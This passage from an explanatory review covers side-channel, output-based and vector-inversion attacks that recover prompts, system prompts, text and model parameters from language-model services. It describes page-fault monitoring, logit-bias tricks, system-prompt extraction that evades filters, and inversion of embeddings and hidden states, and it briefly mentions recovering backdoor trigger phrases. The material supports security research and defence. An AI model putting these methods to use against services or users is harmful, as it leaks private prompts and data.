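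The operator still manages the memory it can't read. It can block access to a page, a unit of 4,096 bytes, and the virtual machine halts with a *page fault* as soon as it tries to use that page. The operator records the fault, removes the block and lets the machine continue. Unlike cache timing, this method doesn't require the operator to guess which reads were fast and which were slow.

Two attacks from 2026 use memory accesses to recover text from language models inside such virtual machines. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them and compares it with the other, TDXRay. TDXRay recovers both prompts and replies by tracking which table entries the tokenizer looks up as it converts between text and tokens. The attacker has to send queries to learn where the entries are in memory, but doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker also doesn't have to break the encryption,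 because the memory addresses are enough to recover the text.

SparSEEty exploits a shortcut in the model's computation. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, which the next step multiplies by that neuron's own weights. In some models, most of these numbers are zero. If four neurons produce 0, 3, 0 and 1, the first and third contribute nothing, so the software can save time by not loading their weights. The weights it loads therefore depend on the token.

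In Llama 2 7B, one neuron's weights for this step fill two pages, so a page fault shows that a particular neuron was active. Jo and colleagues watched only 100 neurons in the first layer, chosen because their combined pattern distinguishes tokens well. To recover the text, the attacker runs their own copy of the model. If the text so far is "My biopsy report", the copy ranks next tokens by probability. The attacker works down the list, computing which of the 100 neurons each candidate would activate, and accepts the first candidate whose activations match the recorded pattern.

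Across five models, the recovered prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer might not notice. The attack still worked when the customer had privately fine-tuned the model, but the attacker then had to monitor 400 neurons.

These scores apply only when the attacker has the weights of the original model and the victim runs it on ordinary processors with software that skips inactive neurons. Llama 2 and Gemma don't naturally produce many zeros, so the researchers added a step that set the smallest half of the values to zero. A customer can avoid this leak by running the full computation, but that wouldn't hide the tokenizer lookups that TDXRay tracks.

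### Physical measurements and stolen weights

A processor's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions also vary with its work. Researchers have used these measurements to study both the model and the text passing through it. Weiss and colleagues cite *CSI NN*, a 2019 paper on working out a neural network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) from electromagnetic emissions. They also cite hardware attacks that recovered numerical weights. Physical attacks usually require an attacker close to the device, as in Alhalawani and colleagues' experiment with a magnetic probe and a Raspberry Pi. Such access is much more plausible with a lost or stolen device than in a locked data centre.

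Copying a large language model this way would be far more work than learning its architecture. An attacker who could extract 1,000 weights per second without errors would need 81 days to copy a model with 7 billion. None of the cache, routing or page-fault attacks above recovers weights, and SparSEEty requires the attacker to have a copy of them already. Another attack can recover some parameters from a model's logits, but it works through the service's interface and needs no access to the machine.

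### Shared data-centre GPUs

Most of these experiments targeted work done on a main processor, and SparSEEty's victim used no graphics card. *MoEcho* is the exception, but its graphics card was in a single workstation and the model wrote one reply at a time. A large commercial service processes tokens from many customers in each step. If each token used six of 64 experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 61 of the 64 experts in each layer. An observer who could see only which experts were active would learn almost nothing about any one customer. Real routing is less even, and counting the tokens at each expert would reveal more, but the counts would still combine tokens from all the customers in the batch.

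Ding and colleagues tested interference from other users running the same model in separate processes. Their accuracy in identifying active experts fell as the number of competing processes rose to three, then levelled off because the hardware couldn't run more at once. They didn't test a server that batches requests from different customers.

The attacker would also have to run code on the GPU that serves the victim, which an ordinary chatbot customer can't do. The operator can, but Jo and colleagues tested confidential computing only on CPUs, and the page faults they used depend on the operator's control of CPU memory. Their results therefore don't show whether a confidential GPU would expose the same patterns.

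## Recovering prompts and parameters from a model's outputs

An attacker with an ordinary account can study a service's outputs without access to the provider's processors. An application's system prompt affects every reply, so the attacker can try to recover the prompt from the replies, a method called prompt inversion. A related attack recovers some of the model's parameters from the scores it assigns to possible next tokens.

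### What one list of probabilities reveals

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered prompts from a single list of the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. They ran Llama 2 7B on 2.33 million instructions and recorded the list that each one produced. They then trained T5, a smaller language model with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct the instructions from the lists. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so they cut each list into 42 pieces and fed them to T5 as if they were words. The trained *inverter* exactly reproduced 27% of instructions it hadn't seen before.

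Many of the other attempts recovered the prompt's structure but got details wrong. The inverter turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into the same kind of question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Names seem hard to recover, and they may be what an attacker most wants from a private prompt.

The model uses these probabilities only to choose one token, yet they preserve much of the earlier text. To investigate, Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Further on in the passage, the change barely affected which tokens were likely to come next, but many bits still differed between the full lists of probabilities for the original and altered text. Much of the lasting information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. For example, a chatbot might begin its reply to the biopsy question with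 "I" whatever the biopsy was of, but a mention of skin would probably raise the tiny probability of " melanoma".

The inverter performed poorly unless it had nearly the whole list of probabilities, and most services return only the highest few. Morris and colleagues got around this with *logit bias*, a setting that lets customers add a number to a token's logit, usually to encourage or ban a word. With randomness turned off, the attacker raises one token's bias until the model switches to that token. The smallest bias that causes the switch equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. Repeating the search for every token recovers the whole list, even if the service returns only text.

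### Compressing the list

The rebuilding takes far fewer queries than the size of the vocabulary suggests. The model's logits are $z=Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ is the vocabulary matrix. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model's *width* $d$, the number of entries in $h$, is 4,096. Then $W$ has 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Since $W$ is fixed and only $h$ can vary, every possible output is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. All outputs therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of the 50,000-dimensional space.

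The toy model from the first section is a small example of this. Its rows were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), so its logits are $z_1=h_2$, $z_2=h_1$ and $z_3=2h_1-h_2$. The third logit equals $2z_2-z_1$ for every prompt, so anyone who knows the first two can calculate it.

In the larger model, choose 4,096 tokens whose rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of the rows is a combination of the others. Let $W_S$ be the square matrix of those rows and $z_S$ the corresponding logits. Then

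$$h=W_S^{-1}z_S \qquad\text{and}\qquad z=W\,W_S^{-1}z_S.$$

Apart from rounding errors, 4,096 of the 50,000 logits contain all the information in the full set, and they take about 8% of the space.

Services report log-probabilities instead of logits, but for any two tokens $i$ and $r$,

$$\log p_i-\log p_r=z_i-z_r.$$

Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token therefore solves the problem, though it requires one extra log-probability, or 4,097 in all. An outsider who doesn't know $W$ still can't calculate $h$, only $h$ multiplied by an unknown matrix. That matrix is the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to work with it.

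A set of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, far more than the roughly 960 needed to encode a 64-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000. A 2026 mathematical proof about hidden states supports the idea that the numbers do contain the prompt's information.

### Reading several steps of the reply

A model produces a new list of probabilities for each token of its reply. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compressed these lists so that an inverter could use many of them at once. They call the method PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences". They estimate that one compressed list for GPT-3.5 Turbo requires about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277, so an attacker could collect 21 compressed lists with fewer log-probabilities than one full list requires.

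The paper's best-known result is an increase in exact recovery from 17% to 60% for programming prompts sent to Llama 2 Chat. The 17% is the rate for output2prompt, a method that reads only text, from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024). The table compares the methods on three sets of prompts: prompts that resemble the inverters' training data, the programming prompts, and user messages that Anthropic collected for research on helpfulness and harmlessness.

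| Method against Llama 2 Chat | General instructions | Programming | Anthropic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best request to repeat the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Morris and colleagues' inverter, tuned for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt, 64 replies | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, PILS is no better overall than the earlier inverter, so the gain comes from the later steps that compression makes practical. Chat models tend to paraphrase a prompt as they answer it. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" only after "fear" had appeared in the reply. An inverter trained on 16 steps also improved from 23.4% to 56.7% on the programming prompts when it received 32 steps.

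The first row of the table, which is the closest to a jailbreak, shows the best of a set of prompts designed to make the model reveal its earlier text. None of these prompts produced an exact copy from the chat model, which was trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Against the base version of Llama 2, which lacks that training, the best of them recovered 61.5% of the programming prompts, while PILS recovered 48.1%. Inversion is therefore most useful against models that refuse to repeat their instructions.

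Two other results make the 60% less alarming. With the same settings, PILS recovered 56.7% of the programming prompts from Llama 2 Chat but only 21.6% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. It also did much worse on system prompts, which are the main target in practice. Its BLEU score, out of 100, was 79.4 for general instructions but only 10.8 for prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. Further training on 50 examples raised the GPT Store score to 16.4.

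### Recovering a model's width and final layer

Two papers from March 2024 showed that the same property of a model's outputs reveals facts about the model: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

To find the width, the attacker sends many random prompts and puts the resulting logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. In the example above, only 4,096 of the columns from 5,000 prompts could be independent. Rounding errors make the independent columns hard to count directly, so the attacker computes the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how far the columns extend in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048. On GPT-2 Small, which has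 a width of 768, it came at 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

The same calculation gives the final layer, $W$, only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown square matrix. The attacker can't remove $G$ by making more queries, because a final layer $WG$ with hidden states $G^{-1}h$ would produce the same logits, $WG\,G^{-1}h=Wh$.

Both groups first had to obtain full lists of logits from a service that showed only the five most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside an unbiased reference token. If $y_i$ and $y_r$ are the log-probabilities that the service reports for a boosted token and the reference token, then

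$$z_i-z_r=y_i-y_r-B.$$

Suppose a token boosted by a bias of 20 has a reported value of −1, and the reference token has a value of −12. The boosted token's logit relative to the reference is then 11 − 20 = −9. Each query reveals four logits this way, so a full list of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants only the width can use far fewer tokens, as long as the number of tokens exceeds the width.

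Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the complete final layer of two older ones, ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but didn't do it. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, about 4,096, which cost under $1,000 to obtain.

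The attack recovers only the final layer, a small part of the model. In the example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that layer has about 205 million parameters, or 3% of a model with 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last one. The most useful thing the attack reveals seems to be the width, a trade secret that helps a competitor estimate the model's size.

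OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after receiving the results, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Refusing the combination doesn't prevent the attack, but it increases the number of queries needed. With logit bias but no log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. At a width of 4,096, one compressed list would take about 15,000 queries instead of about 1,000. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues wrote that some services had deprecated logit bias but that it hadn't disappeared.

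### Inversion from text alone

A provider could stop the methods described so far by returning only text and removing the bias setting, but the text itself would still depend on the prompt. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on single replies, and it recovered no prompts exactly. Zhang and colleagues gave their inverter, output2prompt, 64 replies to the same prompt. The replies differ slightly, so together they reveal more about the prompt than any one of them does. Output2prompt encodes each reply separately, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of replies rather than the square of that number. After training on 30,000 prompts, it exactly recovered 21% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat and 41% from the base model. Using more than 64 replies hardly improved the results.

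To recover a system prompt, the attacker makes ordinary requests, such as asking the chatbot to describe itself in 16 short sentences. These requests don't mention hidden instructions, so filters that look for suspicious prompts don't flag them. The attack also works when an application accepts only a fixed list of questions. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs five replies and no training, because it uses a language model to propose the prompt.

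How well these attacks work depends on what counts as recovery. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Inv²A. It trains a small program to turn replies into vectors, then feeds them to the target model, which writes out the likely prompt. The attacker must have a copy of the model.

| Result against Llama 2 Chat | User prompts, one reply | System prompts, eight replies |
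|---|---|---|
| Every word correct | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 41.8 | 24.3 |
| Cosine similarity, out of 100 | 82.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o's score for similarity | 74.5 | 94.2 |

For system prompts, the last row suggests near-total success, while the first row amounts to two exact copies out of 500. Both may be accurate. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone cloning a chatbot needs only a prompt with the same effect, which a good paraphrase provides. But a paraphrase is of little use to someone looking for a password, a customer's name or the exact wording of a rule.

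Cosine similarity also makes weak recoveries look better than they are. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, requests to repeat the prompt averaged 85.8 out of 100 on similarity but 11.1 on BLEU. Output2prompt's similarity score of 96.7 is a real improvement, but the useful part of the scale is narrow. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out of their results because even poor methods score highly on it.

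Making replies more random gives little protection. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, their method's exact recovery rate fell only from 6.9% to 4.6%. Morris and colleagues had proposed the opposite, returning only text generated at a temperature of 0, as the one foolproof defence. Repeated requests then return identical replies, but an attacker seeking a system prompt can still ask different questions. Ye and colleagues also added noise to the model's first layer. This hindered inversion more than raising the temperature did, but a setting that offered a reasonable balance still reduced the quality of the model's output by about 8%.

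A model's output can lack some of the information needed to recover the prompt. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2", so no inverter can determine from that answer which one the user typed.

### Searching for the exact prompt

A trained inverter guesses the prompt from the model's output. An attacker with the model's weights can also check a guess by running it through their own copy and comparing the outputs. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces SODA, a search method based on this principle.

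There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SODA starts with a blend of all the tokens at each position. It runs the blended prompt through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and uses gradients to shift each blend towards tokens that would reduce the difference. At every step, it also tests the prompt formed by the highest-weighted token at each position. The search ends when that prompt's output matches the target, and restarts from a random blend if it gets stuck.

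The table shows how often SODA recovered random sequences of tokens exactly, given all the logits for one token of output.

| Target model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

SODA's rate averaged 79.5% over lengths from 1 to 10 on the smallest model, compared with 19.7% for the next-best method. The abstract also reports that SODA recovered sentences of up to 17 tokens. These are selected examples, found by running the search from 100 different starting points, and the longest come from the kind of children's stories that the smallest model was trained on. Ordinary sentences are easier to recover than random tokens, but these results give no evidence that SODA could recover a system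 prompt of several hundred tokens from a large commercial model.

An attacker who has the model's weights needs far fewer probabilities. Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on prompts of one to three tokens, varying how much of the output it received. SODA recovered 91.8% of the prompts from the 100 highest logits for one output token, and 85.7% from only the five highest logits for each of 25 output tokens. It recovered 16.7% from 100 tokens of text without logits, so hiding the logits is a good but incomplete defence.

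SODA never recovered a whole prompt when tested on longer prompts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details. It found 139 of about 20,300 private tokens in their correct positions, including nine from passwords. Because this rate is below 1%, an attacker would need a very large collection of outputs and a way to tell correct tokens from incorrect ones.

### What services return in 2026

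In a version of their paper that cites work from 2026, Skapars and colleagues list OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek as providers whose APIs return token probabilities. Which attacks are possible depends on how many probabilities each API returns per token and whether customers can still bias the logits, but the list doesn't include these details.

| What the attacker can get | Without the model's weights | With the model's weights |
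|---|---|---|
| Text only | output2prompt; *Reverse Prompt Engineering* | Inv²A; SODA, rarely |
| Text and a few of the highest probabilities | The same | SODA on short prompts |
| A bias setting that affects the output | Morris and colleagues' inverter; PILS; recovery of the width and final layer | All of these |

The middle row probably describes much of the current market. The right-hand column matters because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of models that they also offer as online services. However, Skapars and colleagues tested SODA only on models far smaller than DeepSeek's, and on none with the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek uses. The other prompt-recovery experiments also mostly targeted small open models or GPT-3.5, so the success rates above are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

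Most of these attacks also require the attacker to send questions to a service that adds the hidden text to them. A service normally does this with its system prompt, but not with another customer's private question. To recover that question, the attacker would have to obtain the replies it produced. Someone might publish a reply, for example, or a service might split a model between several companies' computers, so that the company running the last part sees the reply but not the question.

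### Checking what a service tells its model

The same methods could help users. Morris and colleagues argue that secret prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate. A shopping assistant's users, for example, might reasonably want to know whether its prompt includes an instruction to favour one brand.

Current inversion methods are poorly suited to checking whether a hidden prompt contains suspicious instructions. An inverter might correctly report that the assistant has a friendly tone and recommends products, but omit the brand or name the wrong one. Because it learns from typical prompts and fills gaps with typical text, it is probably most likely to miss unusual instructions. A recovered prompt that contains nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the real one doesn't either.

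An auditor with the model's weights can get firmer evidence on short texts. SODA reported no false matches when it had logits to compare over more than one output token. If somebody accuses a company's model of writing something offensive, Skapars and colleagues suggest using SODA to look for a prompt that would have produced it. They also recovered six secret trigger phrases that the organisers of a research competition had trained into a model to set off harmful behaviour.

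Finlayson and colleagues propose a way for customers to check whether a service has replaced or updated its model without telling anyone. Each model's outputs occupy their own low-dimensional space, which shifts when the provider alters the final layer. A customer who can collect full lists of probabilities could use that space as the model's signature. Removing logit bias to protect the model's parameters also makes this check harder.

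## Recovering text from embeddings, hidden states and gradients

A service can limit the probabilities it returns to customers, but other vectors have to leave the machine that computed them. A search database company receives the embeddings of its clients' documents. In *split inference*, one computer runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a second computer, which runs the rest. This lets a phone use a model too large for its memory. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that outside auditors may also receive hidden states, which can help them detect factual errors and jailbreaks. Storage systems hold KV caches. In *federated training*, participants keep their texts and share only gradients, which show how changes to the model's weights would improve its predictions on those texts.

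These arrangements protect the text only if the recipient can't reconstruct it from the vectors. Recipients often can, although how much they recover depends on the type of vector, the length of the text and whether they have a copy of the model.

### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated the recovery of text from an embedding as a search. If $e$ is the stolen embedding and $\phi$ is the embedding model, the attacker looks for

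$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\,\cos(\phi(x),e),$$

the text whose own embedding is most similar to the stolen one. Nobody can try every text, so their program, Vec2Text, starts with a guess and improves it. A small language model writes the first guess from the stolen embedding. The program submits that guess to the embedding model and gets a second embedding. Another small model then receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version. The program repeats the last two steps up to 50 times.

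In one example, the stolen embedding represented a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year and profession, and its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

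After 50 corrections, a version of the attack that embedded its guesses and used the results as feedback had recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that rewrote its guesses without embedding them. The attacker must be able to submit text to the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million passages to train the attack cost about $35.

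Recovery falls sharply as texts get longer. The table shows the best results on texts similar to the training data, with the program keeping several candidate texts in each round.

| Embedding model and source of text | Length | Recovered exactly | BLEU, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open), Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% | 83.4 |
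| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% | 55.0 |

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these tests and obtained 94.0% in the first row and 8.1% in the last. They couldn't reproduce the middle row because Morris and colleagues hadn't released the version of the attack trained on 32-token texts. A version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the short texts. An attacker who doesn't know a text's length could train several versions for different text lengths and keep the output whose embedding is closest to the target.

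Recovering only part of a text can be enough to identify the person it describes. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. It recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. The inverter that worked from token probabilities tended to replace names with similar ones. Vec2Text also made small errors in names, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson", but a reader with a patient list could probably correct this error.

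Inversion can recover even text with no obvious meaning. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a 2015 leak with ada-002. Vec2Text recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", and 4% of the hard ones, despite having no training on passwords. The version for GTR-base recovered none.

Newer commercial embedding models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. On texts of 60 to 80 characters, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly from OpenAI's embeddings and 31.6% from Mistral's. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health instructions may have been easier to recover because many used stock phrases. They were also general questions and requests, so the results are little evidence of how well the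 attack would work on medical records.

These rates probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and one candidate per round. With those settings, and on texts unlike its training data, Vec2Text recovered 11.1% of general instructions from embeddings made by GTR-base, the model used for the 92.0% result in the table.

Vec2Text queries the embedding model at every correction, which an outsider could not do with a company's private model. Morris and colleagues note, however, that most companies rely on the same few large models. They suggest that an attacker could train an imitation of the embedding model to reduce queries to the original.

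### Why different prompts give different hidden states

An embedding has the same size however long the text is, while a layer's hidden states include one vector for every token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that even the last of these vectors almost always differs from one prompt to another. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's hidden state at the last position, for a prompt $s$ and model weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one,

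$$s\neq s' \implies r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta).$$

Such a function is *injective*. The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be *real-analytic*, a strict form of smoothness in which a power series exactly matches the function near each point. The initial weights must be random draws from a continuous distribution, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

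A toy model with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates the proof. Suppose prompt A produces the state $\theta^2$ and prompt B produces $3\theta$. The two states are equal only if $\theta$ is exactly 0 or 3, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either.

For a real model, Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the two prompts' states,

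$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first possibility. If the last tokens differ, the weights can pass the last token's vector straight through the model. If only earlier tokens differ, an attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. Since there are finitely many possible prompts, the probability that any pair of them shares a state is also zero.

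The proof shows that training won't move the weights onto one of these exceptional sets, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set with zero volume. Somebody could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

The researchers also looked for collisions in six models by comparing the states of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.620 in the final layer but only 0.001 in the first.

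### SipIt, one token at a time

SipIt, an algorithm from the same paper, recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every token position. The attacker also needs the model's weights. Suppose the prompt is "My biopsy report". The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model until "My" reproduces that state. Once the attacker knows the first token, the second state depends only on the second token. The attacker tries continuations of "My" until " biopsy" matches, then does the same for the third token.

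A prompt of $T$ tokens therefore takes at most $T|V|$ checks, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the worst case for a 20-token prompt is

$$20\times 50{,}257 = 1{,}005{,}140$$

checks, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. An attacker probing a shared cache makes the same saving when the cache matches prompts one token at a time.

SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. On Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to four bits, SipIt recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without error. It tried about 0.21% of the vocabulary, or roughly 270 tokens, at each position.

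### Missing positions, noise and rounding

The theorem applies to hidden states and doesn't make a chatbot's replies invertible, because the user receives only tokens chosen from the resulting probabilities, and many prompts can lead to the same reply. An attacker who has only the last hidden state can't use SipIt, which also needs the states at the earlier positions. The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits that last state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for finding it to future work.

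The number of checks rises quickly when hidden states are missing. If one position's state is missing, the attacker has to test that token together with the next one, which takes up to 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, checks. Two missing positions in a row raise the maximum to about 127 trillion. If only the last state of a 20-token prompt is available, the attacker is back to searching 10⁹⁴ prompts. A language model could suggest likely words for a short gap, but this would help less with a password or an account number.

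SipIt can tolerate some noise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. Recovery works if the error in the observed state is smaller than $\Delta/2$, because the true token remains the closest match.

Rounding also limits the theorem, which treats hidden states as exact real numbers. Each hidden state in Llama 3 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, possible prompts outnumber possible states and some prompts must share one. Most of those prompts would be meaningless strings, so this may never matter for ordinary text.

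Rounding a model's weights is less of an obstacle, because an attacker with the same rounded weights can reproduce the same states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in three models after rounding the weights to four or eight bits, and the smallest distance between final states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2.

### Attacks on deep layers

Dong and colleagues published a different attack in July 2025, designed to work even when the attacker sees only a deep layer. Like SipIt, their main version uses the model's weights and the states at every position, but it recovers all the tokens at once. It starts with arbitrary input vectors and adjusts them until they produce the observed states, then replaces each vector with the nearest token vector in the vocabulary.

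This works well for early layers. In deeper layers, the gradients that guide the search can become very large and lead it away from the right input. Dong and colleagues therefore built each input vector as a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed basis vectors and adjusted only the weights, which they kept within bounds. The table shows results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Token F1 measures how many tokens the recovered and original texts share.

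| Layer seen by the attacker | Method | Recovered exactly | Token F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct adjustment | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0 |

A company that keeps the first half of a model on its own computers therefore gets only partial protection. The attack also recovered much of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token F1 of 86.9. It recovered none of the long prompts from that model perfectly, and some errors were foreign words or near-synonyms. But it exactly recovered 50% to 64% of long programming prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder. Dong and colleagues suspect that a small difference in how Qwen computes attention makes its states easier to invert.

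An auditor may see hidden states without having the weights. For this case, the researchers trained a separate language model to translate hidden states back into text, using states the attacker had collected for their own prompts. This model recovered 61.4% of short instructions exactly when they resembled its training data. On another set of prompts, averaging 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly, but token F1 was 72.9. A version trained on general conversations did well on long mental-health questions but couldn't produce meaningful text from programming prompts.

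*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) recovers prompts from the final-layer hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Its method works through the positions in order, as SipIt does, but adjusts a continuous vector for each token and chooses a real token only at the end. On 10-token prompts, exact recovery rose from 66.9% with the standard settings to 97.5% with the most accurate ones.

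Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this improvement to checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens at each position instead of 2,000, but much of it probably came from also doubling the maximum number of adjustment steps from 1,000 to 2,000. In another experiment, with the limit on nearby tokens fixed at 2,000, raising the number of steps from 250 to 2,000 increased exact recovery from about 14% to 84%.

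On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The new method's main contribution is a way to tell when recovery has failed. After a wrong token, the difference between the predicted and observed states rises sharply and stays high, so an attacker can detect the error without knowing the original text.

The most frequent errors involved common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski argue that this is because common words have many close neighbours among the token vectors, and that sensitive words are therefore easier to recover. They may be right, but common words also occur more often, so they would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover.

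### Stolen caches and shared gradients

A KV cache contains vectors that the model computes directly from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache as a possible source for SipIt, and Dong and colleagues expect their methods to extend to caches, but their reported recovery rates are for hidden states.

The model's design suggests an even simpler attack on the first layer. A token's value vector in that layer is its row in the embedding table, rescaled and multiplied by a fixed matrix. In models such as Llama, which apply position information only to queries and keys, this vector is the same wherever the token appears. An attacker with the weights can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary, then look up each stolen vector in that list. The small model used earlier to calculate cache sizes stores 512 value numbers per token in each layer, so the attacker is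 unlikely to confuse two tokens, even after some rounding. Value vectors in later layers also depend on the preceding text, so if only those leak, the attacker has to work through the prompt in order.

Gradients leak text because they contain traces of a layer's inputs. For a layer that computes $y=Wx$, the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top},$$

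where $x_t$ is the input vector for token $t$ and $\delta_t$ shows how the error changes with the layer's output for that token. With one token, $x=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,-1)$, the gradient's rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Both are multiples of the input, so anyone who sees the gradient learns the input's direction.

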